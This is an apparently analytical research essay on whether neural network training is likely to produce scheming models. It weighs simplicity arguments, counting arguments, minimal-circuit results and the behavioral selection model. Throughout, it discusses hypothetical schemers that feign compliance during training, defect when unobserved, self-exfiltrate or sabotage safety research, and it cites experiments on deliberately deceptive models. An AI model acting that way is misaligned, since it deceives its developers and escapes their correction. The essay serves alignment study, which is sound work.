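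He is right not to, because odds of 10¹⁵ depend on several strong assumptions. One is that the honest goal has a pointer of average length. Carlsmith suggests that concepts that matter during training might be easier to turn into goals, which would help honest goals as well as a schemer's. He imagines a numbered database of concepts in which the developers' goal is at location 12,634 and some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100. Pointing to location n takes about log₂ n bits, so the pointer to a schemer's goal at location 100 would be only 7 bits shorter, which would favor that goal by 126 to 1. If the developers' goal was also near the front, the advantage could disappear or reverse.

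The preference for short descriptions may also be weaker than 2^(−K). If probability falls as 2^(−K/10), a 50-bit difference gives odds of only 32 to 1. The sampling experiments that found a steep preference used small networks and simple measures of complexity, and nobody has measured this preference for goals inside a large language model.

The assumption that an honest model and a schemer score equally well in training is perhaps the most fragile. A Bayesian learner multiplies the prior odds by a factor that depends on how well each candidate fits the data. An honest model would cancel a 50-bit disadvantage in the prior if it fitted the whole training set 50 bits better, which is 0.00005 bits per example over a million examples. A schemer that occasionally misjudged what its developers wanted could easily lose that much, but so could an honest model whose pointer was slightly wrong, which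 is the problem that worries Hubinger.

Carlsmith has another doubt about applying a simplicity preference to goals. Simple theories often predict well because the world contains simple patterns, but there is no "true goal" for a simple goal to match. This is a good objection if training prefers simplicity because simplicity helps prediction. It is weaker if the preference comes from parameter volume, since a function with many spare weights takes up more of parameter space whether it concerns goals or facts about the world.

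Hubinger also measures the problem in bits. If schemers have an advantage of 10 bits, he thinks a modest intervention might be enough, such as combining several models. If the advantage is 10,000 bits, developers may have to redesign training from scratch. Carlsmith's 50 bits would be much closer to the easier case, but that figure covers only the comparison between two individual goals, not how many goals of each kind there are.

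Even a strong preference for simple goals would not favour schemers alone. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) points out that a model that seeks reward for its own sake also has one general motivation that works in every context. That motivation, like a schemer's, might take fewer parameters than a collection of habits for particular situations. Simplicity may therefore count against complicated human values and collections of habits without favouring scheming over reward-seeking. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger has written that predicting the next token is about as simple a goal as the simplest long-term one, which is part of why Hubinger is less worried about schemers arising in pretraining.

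### From gold coins to hydrogen

Carlsmith points out an odd consequence of the simplicity argument. Suppose "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model that knows a lot about the world. If training selects very strongly for simple goals, and the route it takes does not affect the result, then a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, even though hydrogen played no part in its training. Carlsmith is sceptical, and notes that people who worry about schemers usually imagine goals with some connection to the training task, such as getting gold forever.

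The reachability reading gives a reason for this scepticism. Gradient descent could build a hydrogen goal only if some small step toward it noticeably lowered the loss. A slight interest in hydrogen does not help a model collect coins. The interest would help only once it was strong and long-term enough to give the model a reason to cooperate with its training. In this respect the hydrogen goal resembles parity, where a partly correct solution does no better than a guess.

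"Gold coins forever" is a more likely destination. In a second argument, for the case where the route does matter, Hubinger describes how a model might get there:

1. Early in training, the model comes to care about something close to the training goal, such as coins in the current task.
2. It learns a great deal about the world, including how its own training works.
3. Gradient descent extends its goal from coins now to coins at any time.
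4. The model realizes that playing along now will get it more coins later. Its score jumps, because it now uses everything it knows about what its developers want.

Hubinger thinks the route to an honest goal is longer. He compares a model on this route to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother. Training has to correct the model's pointer to its goal in each case where the rule fails, and each correction helps less than the one before.

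A commenter on the talk doubts that the third step is as easy as it sounds. The model needs to be able to plan over long periods, and some early goals may be tied to a particular moment, such as wrapping up when a task is nearly finished. The commenter also argues that a model improves its understanding of the training goal mainly by using that understanding to choose actions. If so, the model would have no large store of unused knowledge that could suddenly raise its score. It is also unclear whether small changes toward the third step would each improve the score, since a model that cares only slightly about later coins has little reason to comply with training to get them.

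The length of the goal hardly matters in this second argument. Training could select "gold coins forever" over "maximize hydrogen" even if it takes more bits, because it is close to the goal the model already has. So on the reachability reading, most of the case for schemers has to rest on which changes improve the score along the way, and the pruning and quantization results offer little evidence about that.

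Simplicity could matter again after a model starts scheming. From then on, its score no longer depends on its ultimate goal, so Hubinger expects only regularization, such as weight decay, to keep changing that goal. Carlsmith sees a difficulty with this, because a schemer plays along partly to stop training from changing its goal. If it knows that training will simplify the goal anyway, it has less reason to play along.

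In discussion, Hubinger replied that a model should allow for the possibility that its goal is the one training favours. Carlsmith answers that a model that can tell its goal is not the simplest would have no reason to think training favours that goal. The difficulty is serious only if training strongly favours simple goals, but the simplicity argument depends on that too.

### Could the smallest circuit be a schemer?

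Other researchers have hoped that small size would rule out scheming. In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), Paul Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task never contains a "daemon". A daemon is a goal-directed process that predicts well only because this serves some other aim, and that may stop when circumstances change. If part of a circuit computes whether to predict well and always gets "yes", a smaller circuit could have "yes" built in and leave out that computation, which would also remove its ability to get a different answer.

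He did not have a proof. The natural way to prove the claim would be to describe a procedure that turns any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller circuit without one. But the daemon's reasoning might be scrambled throughout the circuit, as in cryptographic methods for hiding how a program works. In that case, no efficient procedure could find the smaller circuit, even if it existed.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argued that smallness is not enough. His construction goes as follows:

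1. Take a large family of tasks of the form "classify this image, given these labelled examples". Storing an answer for every task gets more expensive as the family grows, but one learning procedure can handle them all.
2. Assume that the smallest circuit for the family therefore searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) for the task in front of it, and then runs that policy.
3. Assume that on at least one task, the policy it finds is deceptive. This could happen because the pressure to be small applies to the search as a whole and not to the policies it finds. The cheapest search might, for example, look for policies with short descriptions.
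4. Combine the whole family into a single task. The smallest circuit for that task has to meet the same requirement as before, so it is the same circuit, and it behaves deceptively on some inputs.

The argument depends mostly on its second and third steps. One commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property specific to deception, so it would apply equally to any other behaviour such a circuit might show. Another questioned the second step, arguing that people use machine learning to recognize images because they cannot write a direct program, but the smallest circuit could contain that program, or a set of ready-made rules and a way to choose between them. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of convex (bowl-shaped) functions, where it seems hard to do better than a method like gradient descent if the set of functions is large enough.

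That reply makes it plausible that the smallest circuits for some tasks perform a search, but it is still an assumption that the search would ever find a schemer. Hubinger's construction therefore removes the guarantee Christiano hoped for, without showing that the smallest circuit for an ordinary task is likely to be deceptive.

### Slack leaves room for scheming

The question about smallest circuits matters in practice for trained networks only if training gets close to the smallest circuit. Christiano himself did not think the question mattered much in itself, because nearly all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, for example by using the same weights in several places. The compression gap is a second reason to doubt its importance, since when a network has many unneeded weights, the existence of a smaller honest circuit does not mean that training will find it.

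On the loose-minimizer reading, simplicity can still be a reason to expect honesty if scheming enlarges the circuit by more than the slack. Suppose again that circuit size varies independently by 1% between runs. If scheming makes a circuit 0.1% larger, the honest model has only a 53% chance of being smaller. If scheming adds 5%, the chance is above 99.9%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows how much scheming would actually add. But the machinery that decides when to defect could plausibly take up far more of a network than a 50-parameter pointer, so a preference for small circuits might well favour honesty overall.

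The reachability reading adds another obstacle. If a schemer already gets a perfect score, gradient descent has no error to correct, so removing the schemer's extra reasoning would not improve the score. Only a separate pressure on size could remove that reasoning. On the no-minimizing reading there is no such pressure, although training could still select against scheming if the extra reasoning hurt performance.

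A related hope is that training might eventually remove scheming. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a schemer may never need to do anything in training except seek reward. The parts that would make it act differently later might then atrophy, leaving an ordinary reward-seeker. Removing them would also make the model simpler. Compressibility weakens this hope, because it shows that training can leave many weights in place that the network hardly needs. Weight decay might remove idle parts, but a schemer could use the same planning machinery in training and afterwards, so that machinery would not be idle.

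Developers could penalize computation themselves. An ordinary network performs the same number of operations on each token whether or not it schemes, so Hubinger describes its size as more of a hard cap on computation than a preference for less. A model that writes out its reasoning can use more or fewer steps, and developers can reward it for using fewer. Hubinger expects this to discourage deceptive reasoning on easy inputs, where it adds unnecessary steps. On hard inputs that need long reasoning anyway, he thinks deception might still be the easiest way to score well, and the model could also do some of its deceptive reasoning without writing it down.

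## What the readings mean for counting arguments about scheming

Carlsmith's estimate that a schemer saves at most 50 parameters compares one honest goal with one scheming goal. Counting arguments depend on how many goals of each kind there are. Even if each scheming goal is unlikely, enough of them could together be more likely than honesty. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: a process that draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys will probably produce an X, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

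### Strict and hazy counting

Carlsmith compares schemers with three other kinds of model. "Training saints" directly pursue the goal that training rewards. Reward-seekers want reward itself, but only within the current episode, the stretch of time whose results training pushes the model to care about. A third group pursues some other goal without trying to score well in training. Schemers try to score well in training in order to serve a goal that extends beyond the episode.

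The strict counting argument runs as follows:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can get high reward with almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, provided that scheming is a good strategy for it.
3. So more schemers than non-schemers get high reward.
4. Other things equal, training will probably select a schemer.

The counting argument counts models by their goals, and its last step works only if training is about equally likely to produce each model. Carlsmith sets out the argument but does not endorse it, because one would first need to know which networks training tends to produce. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes present the counting argument as part of a simplicity argument.

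Carlsmith prefers a hazy version of the counting argument. In this version, there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is some further reason why training would avoid them. The argument doesn't define a "way" or conclude that scheming is the most likely outcome. Carlsmith admits that it is not especially principled, but he thinks some version of it lies behind most other arguments for expecting schemers.

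### The same count predicts overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize, because there are far more ways to overfit than to generalize. A network that generalizes has to give the right answers on new data, while one that overfits can give any answers.

Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

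19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

which has about 430 million digits. A function picked at random from this set would get about one new sum in 20,000 right. Yet the trained network did generalize.

Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent the bad functions, which a defender of counting might deny. They cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. They were usually close, in weight space, to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

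Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some. Its answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. Dividing them into "schemes" and "doesn't scheme" gives scheming a probability of one half, while listing a thousand scheming goals and one honest goal gives it 99.9%.

They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection doesn't support that estimate, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming. They briefly mention some evidence against it. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when subtle cues suggest that it could succeed. Parity, whose answer flips when any relevant bit flips, is an example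 of how hard such sensitive functions can be to learn. But a capable model might already have a concept such as "nobody is checking", and behaviour that depends on an existing concept could be much easier to learn.

### Hubinger's reply

In the comments on the essay, Hubinger says that the counting argument for overfitting fails because it counts functions when it should count programs. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one function is the line, and many others fit the points but do something arbitrary elsewhere. But a program for the line is short, and its spare bits can take any value, so more programs compute the line than memorize the points. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts generalization.

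He then applies the same count to scheming. Let a be the number of bits in the simplest honest objective. A scheming objective needs l bits to make it long-term and b more to say what the model wants. If any setting of those b bits gives a workable goal, there are 2^b scheming objectives, each with a probability proportional to 2^(−(l+b)). Their total is

2^b × 2^(−(l+b)) = 2^(−l)

compared with 2^(−a) for honesty. Schemers are therefore likelier overall whenever l is less than a, even if every scheming objective is longer than the honest one. With a = 20, l = 15 and b = 10, for example, each scheming objective takes 25 bits and is 32 times less likely than the honest one. But there are 1,024 of them, so together they are 32 times *more* likely.

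This keeps the form of the counting argument, but the result depends entirely on whether l is less than a. Hubinger accepts that one could dispute that condition, although he thinks even a single scheming objective is probably simpler than an honest one. Another commenter points out that Hubinger also assumes only one non-scheming objective gets high reward. Many goals that closely track reward might also get high reward, and a model with one of them need not be a schemer.

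A later commenter asks what counting adds if one already weights each goal by its simplicity. Counting sums the small probabilities of many goals, a step that a comparison between two individual goals leaves out. On this view, the counting argument and the simplicity argument describe the same calculation. A third commenter explains this by comparing the instruction "the goal is helpfulness" with the shorter "the goal is", where whatever random bits come next supply the goal.

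### One honest goal and a thousand scheming goals

The result of a counting argument can depend on whether one counts goals or weight settings. Suppose a toy network has 100 weights, each either 0 or 1, and exactly 1,001 goals would lead to a perfect training score. One goal is honest and the other 1,000 lead to scheming. The honest goal requires specific values for 40 weights and leaves 60 free, so 2⁶⁰ weight settings produce it. Each scheming goal requires specific values for at least 40 weights.

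Counting functions means counting patterns of behaviour. Schemers with different goals will often behave alike, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. Suppose the thousand scheming goals lead to only ten different patterns across all the inputs the network could ever receive.

| What one counts | Scheming : honest | Share that scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | 1,000 : 1 | 99.9% |
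| Functions | 10 : 1 | 91% |
| Weight settings, scheming goals fix no extra weights | 1,000 : 1 | 99.9% |
| Weight settings, 5 extra | 31 : 1 | 97% |
| Weight settings, 10 extra | 0.98 : 1 | 49% |
| Weight settings, 15 extra | 0.03 : 1 | 3% |

The scheming goals lose their majority at ten extra weights, because 2¹⁰ is just over 1,000. In general, N scheming goals lose their majority once each fixes more than log₂ N extra weights. That takes 20 extra weights for a million goals and 30 for a billion. So a small difference in complexity can outweigh a huge number of possible goals.

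The flip assumes that the number of scheming goals stays at a thousand as the goals get more complex. In Hubinger's calculation, that number doubles with each bit added to b, which exactly cancels the drop in each goal's probability. Extra bits lower the schemers' total probability only if all schemers need them, because those bits add to l. An example might be the machinery for deciding when to defect.

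Anyone who counts goals also assumes that a model has a goal separate from its other machinery. Belrose and Pope doubt this, and think a trained model is more likely to have many habits that depend on context, which people may or may not summarize as a goal. If they are right, a goal is a poor unit to count, and counting goals does little to help predict which network training will produce.

### Do programs tell us anything about networks?

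Belrose rejected the comparison with programs because training searches only among the weight settings of a fixed-size network. Hubinger answered that one can easily restrict the calculation to fixed-size algorithms, and that he usually does. Belrose asked for an example of how this would work.

The restriction is indeed easy for programs, since the random 100-bit programs described earlier all have the same length and still favour simple functions. The toy network works the same way. But both examples assume that unused parts can take any value. In a real network, an unused neuron still constrains some of the weights, which blocked Bushnaq's attempt to prove a similar result for transformers. So a fixed size does not prevent the calculation, as Hubinger says, but Belrose is right to ask why its result should apply to neural networks.

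Alex Turner noted in the same discussion that a draft of the essay had described the mistake as counting functions instead of weight settings. Hubinger said he would be much happier with that diagnosis, and that the counting arguments he likes have always been about weight settings. One critic found this hard to reconcile with Hubinger's 2022 talk, which said there was essentially only one way to be a model like Christ, even though countless weight settings could produce such a model. Hubinger replied that the talk was a high-level presentation, and that researchers do not understand the space of weights well enough to do the count effectively.

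Belrose thinks the correct calculation would use the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting weights. Because this distribution does not treat all possibilities equally, Belrose would not call the result a counting argument. The disagreement is partly about what to call the argument, since Hubinger's version also gives some goals more probability than others.

### Bob's restaurant

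In his reply, Carlsmith defends the hazy argument as a way to reason when one knows little about what training favours. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, one should think there is a substantial chance he ate Chinese food. Now suppose the city also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and Bob turns out to have gone golfing. Counting venues would have favoured the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think this error should change one's guess about the restaurant much.

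Carlsmith concedes that the same reasoning would have given overfitting a substantial probability, and thinks that would have been reasonable before anyone had trained a network. The success of trained networks could be evidence against scheming if it showed a bias in training that also disfavours schemers. But Belrose and Pope would have to say what that bias is. If it is towards simplicity, the question is whether schemers are simpler than other models. Carlsmith would prefer direct evidence about what training favours, because good evidence of that kind would outweigh any counting argument.

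I think this reply refutes the claim that counting provides *no* evidence, but the evidence is still weak. We don't know Bob's tastes, whereas researchers already know that training is enormously selective among the functions that fit the data. The more selective a process is, the less we can infer about its result just by counting the possibilities.

The game CoinRun gives some evidence of how training chooses between goals. An agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. A commenter on the essay takes this as evidence against the idea that training will arrive at one of the many strange goals that fit the data. Another replies that CoinRun agents are far too limited to scheme. For a model that can scheme, moving the coin rules out very few goals, because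 a schemer would collect the coin wherever it was.

### Counting under the loose-minimizer reading

If training always found the smallest circuit, counting arguments would be irrelevant. Training would produce the honest circuit if it were even one weight smaller than every scheming circuit, no matter how many scheming circuits there were.

With slack, training can also produce the larger circuits. In the toy network, suppose that each scheming circuit needs 45 weights instead of 40, and that training is equally likely to produce any weight setting that uses no more than some limit. With a limit of 40 weights, only the honest circuit fits. With a limit of 45, the honest circuit has five spare weights and so 32 possible settings, while the thousand scheming circuits have one setting each. Training is then about 31 times as likely to produce a scheming circuit as the honest one. Raising the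 limit to 100 multiplies both totals by 2⁵⁵ and leaves the ratio unchanged.

The first bit of slack therefore matters a great deal, because it allows circuits that scheme, but further slack favours neither schemers nor honest models. In large models, the slack is probably far greater than the difference in circuit size between two goals. A loose minimizer might still favour the smaller circuits within the limit, which would make honest models more likely in this example, but the pruning experiments give little sign that training is sensitive to such small differences.

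Hubinger cites one result that might reflect slack. His team trained language models to behave deceptively and then gave them safety training, which removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. Large models may have more room for machinery that safety training doesn't use, but other differences between the models could also explain the result. A critic in the discussion adds that deception trained in directly may be easier or harder to remove than deception a model develops to serve its own goal.

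### Counting only the goals that training can reach

On the reachability reading, a goal adds nothing to the count if no path leads to it from the starting network. Goldstein and colleagues trained some networks to generalize badly. These networks were close to ones that generalize well, but ordinary training did not find them. This could be because no good path leads to them or because they occupy little of the weight space. In either case, the existence of such networks is a poor guide to whether training will find them.

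Carlsmith describes three paths to a goal that extends beyond the episode:

- The model acquires the goal before it understands that it is in training, and begins to scheme once it does.
- The model already understands its situation, and then acquires the goal for reasons unrelated to scheming.
- The model understands its situation, and gradient descent gives it the goal *because* the goal would make it scheme and so get more reward.

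The first two paths are plausible because goals may not have time limits by default. But training penalizes a long-term goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward now for a later benefit. These paths also lead mainly to goals that do well in training before any scheming begins, which would exclude most of the wide range of goals that makes the counting argument impressive.

The third path allows a wider range of goals, since a goal only has to motivate scheming. However, gradient descent would have to turn an honest model into a schemer through tiny changes that each improve the reward. Carlsmith calls this a serious objection but does not think it rules the path out. People once found it just as hard to believe that eyes could evolve in small steps.

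It is natural here to count training runs. Suppose 90% of random starts lead to the honest goal, and one start in 100,000 leads to each of the thousand scheming goals. Schemers would then appear in only 1% of runs, even though scheming goals outnumber honest ones 1,000 to 1. These numbers are invented, and the true ones could favour schemers. Training must also find a path to an honest goal, and Hubinger thinks that path is longer than the path to a scheming one.

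### Counting without a preference for small circuits

Even if gradient descent does not favour small circuits, anyone counting goals or circuits still needs a measure of how likely each one is. Parameter volume is the obvious candidate. It matches the toy table's count of weight settings, and drawing the weights from their starting distribution would meet Belrose's demand. But volume predicts the results of training less well once networks learn new internal features, and nobody has measured the volume of a goal in a large language model.

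The strength of the preference for simplicity matters as well. If a function's probability halves with each extra bit, ten extra bits are enough to cancel the advantage of having a thousand scheming goals for every honest one. If it takes ten extra bits to halve the probability, cancelling the same advantage takes about 100. A weaker preference therefore strengthens the counting argument when scheming goals are more complex than honest ones. When scheming goals are simpler, a strong preference also favors schemers, and an argument for scheming based on the simplicity of those goals depends on the preference being strong.

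### The behavioral selection model

More recent work uses counting as one consideration among several. The behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris published in December 2025, is based on the idea that training strengthens whatever parts of an AI produce rewarded behaviour. To assess a possible motivation, one works out what an AI with that motivation would do, and how those actions would affect whether the motivation keeps its influence in deployment.

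Take a coding model that gets reward for passing tests and for pleasing an automated judge. A motivation to write correct code does fairly well, but it loses reward whenever a test is faulty. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that can do as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after deployment, for its own sake.
- Schemers want that influence as a means to some long-term end.
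- "Kludges" are mixtures of narrower motivations that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

All three can behave identically in training, so selection alone does not determine which one emerges. The outcome also depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call an implicit prior, which is everything other than rewarded behaviour that makes one motivation more likely than another. They say the counting argument favours schemers over fitness-seekers, because a great many long-term goals lead to scheming. A bias towards faster computation may favour fitness-seekers, which can skip the reasoning about why reward serves some further end.

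One commenter objected that a counting argument is valid only if it is grounded in a discussion of the neural network prior, meaning how likely a network is to have each motivation before considering its behaviour. The toy table supports the objection, since the same thousand goals give schemers either 99.9% or 3% of the total. Mallen and Shlegeris refer readers to Carlsmith for the sense in which schemers are more numerous, but he does not settle what to count either.

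The model also includes reasons to discount the tally. A schemer might try to copy itself off the company's computers or deliberately do poor work on safety research, and so lose influence that a fitness-seeker would keep. If this made each scheming goal ten times less likely to survive, an advantage of 1,000 to 1 would fall to 100 to 1. Current AI models also keep many habits from pretraining, and probably never try some of the tricks that would earn them more reward. A prior for such models has to start from a network that has already learned to imitate human text, not from random weights.

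In a 2026 clarification, Mallen stressed that AIs that behave identically in training can behave very differently after deployment, which is why their motivations matter. He also said that the original model left out how an AI's own reflection might change what it wants, and that reflection might be the main influence. If so, even a correct count of the goals that training produces would not be a count of the goals that advanced models end up with.

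### Can compression evidence settle the count?

Compression results bear on whether a counting argument should count functions or weight settings. If engineers can round or delete most of a network's weights without much effect, many different weight settings compute nearly the same function. Functions are then unlikely to have equal shares of the weight space, so there is little reason to give them equal probability. This counts against the strict counting argument if that argument treats functions as equally likely, and it supports Hubinger's explanation of why the counting argument for overfitting fails.

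But compressibility cannot show whether schemers or honest models have the larger total. That depends on the difference in how many weights they leave free, while pruning and quantization measure how many weights one trained network can spare. In the toy network, an honest model compresses from 100 weights to 40, a factor of 2.5, and a schemer with five extra weights compresses to 45, a factor of 2.2. In a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, a ten-bit difference would be ten bits out of 16 trillion. No existing compression method is nearly that precise, and a small change in the tolerance would change the compressed size by far more than ten bits.

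A larger difference might be measurable. Researchers could train pairs of models from the same starting weights, give one of each pair a deceptive goal, and compare how far each compresses at the same tolerance. If scheming required 1% more weights, comparing many pairs might reveal the difference. But the result would apply to schemers that researchers made on purpose, and it would not show how many scheming goals training can reach.

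John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks compression can support a better counting argument. In a comment, he agrees that Belrose and Pope refute a common version. He argues that training might favour a general-purpose search procedure, which can work toward many goals, because one such procedure is a compact way to solve many problems. He thinks large networks generalize for the same reason. If training does favour such a procedure, counting the goals it could serve would make more sense. But he doubts, with low confidence, that including one saves space in current architectures, and he says that nobody understands search or the biases of neural networks well enough to make the argument formal. Belrose finds the argument confused and wants a rigorous definition of "search" first.
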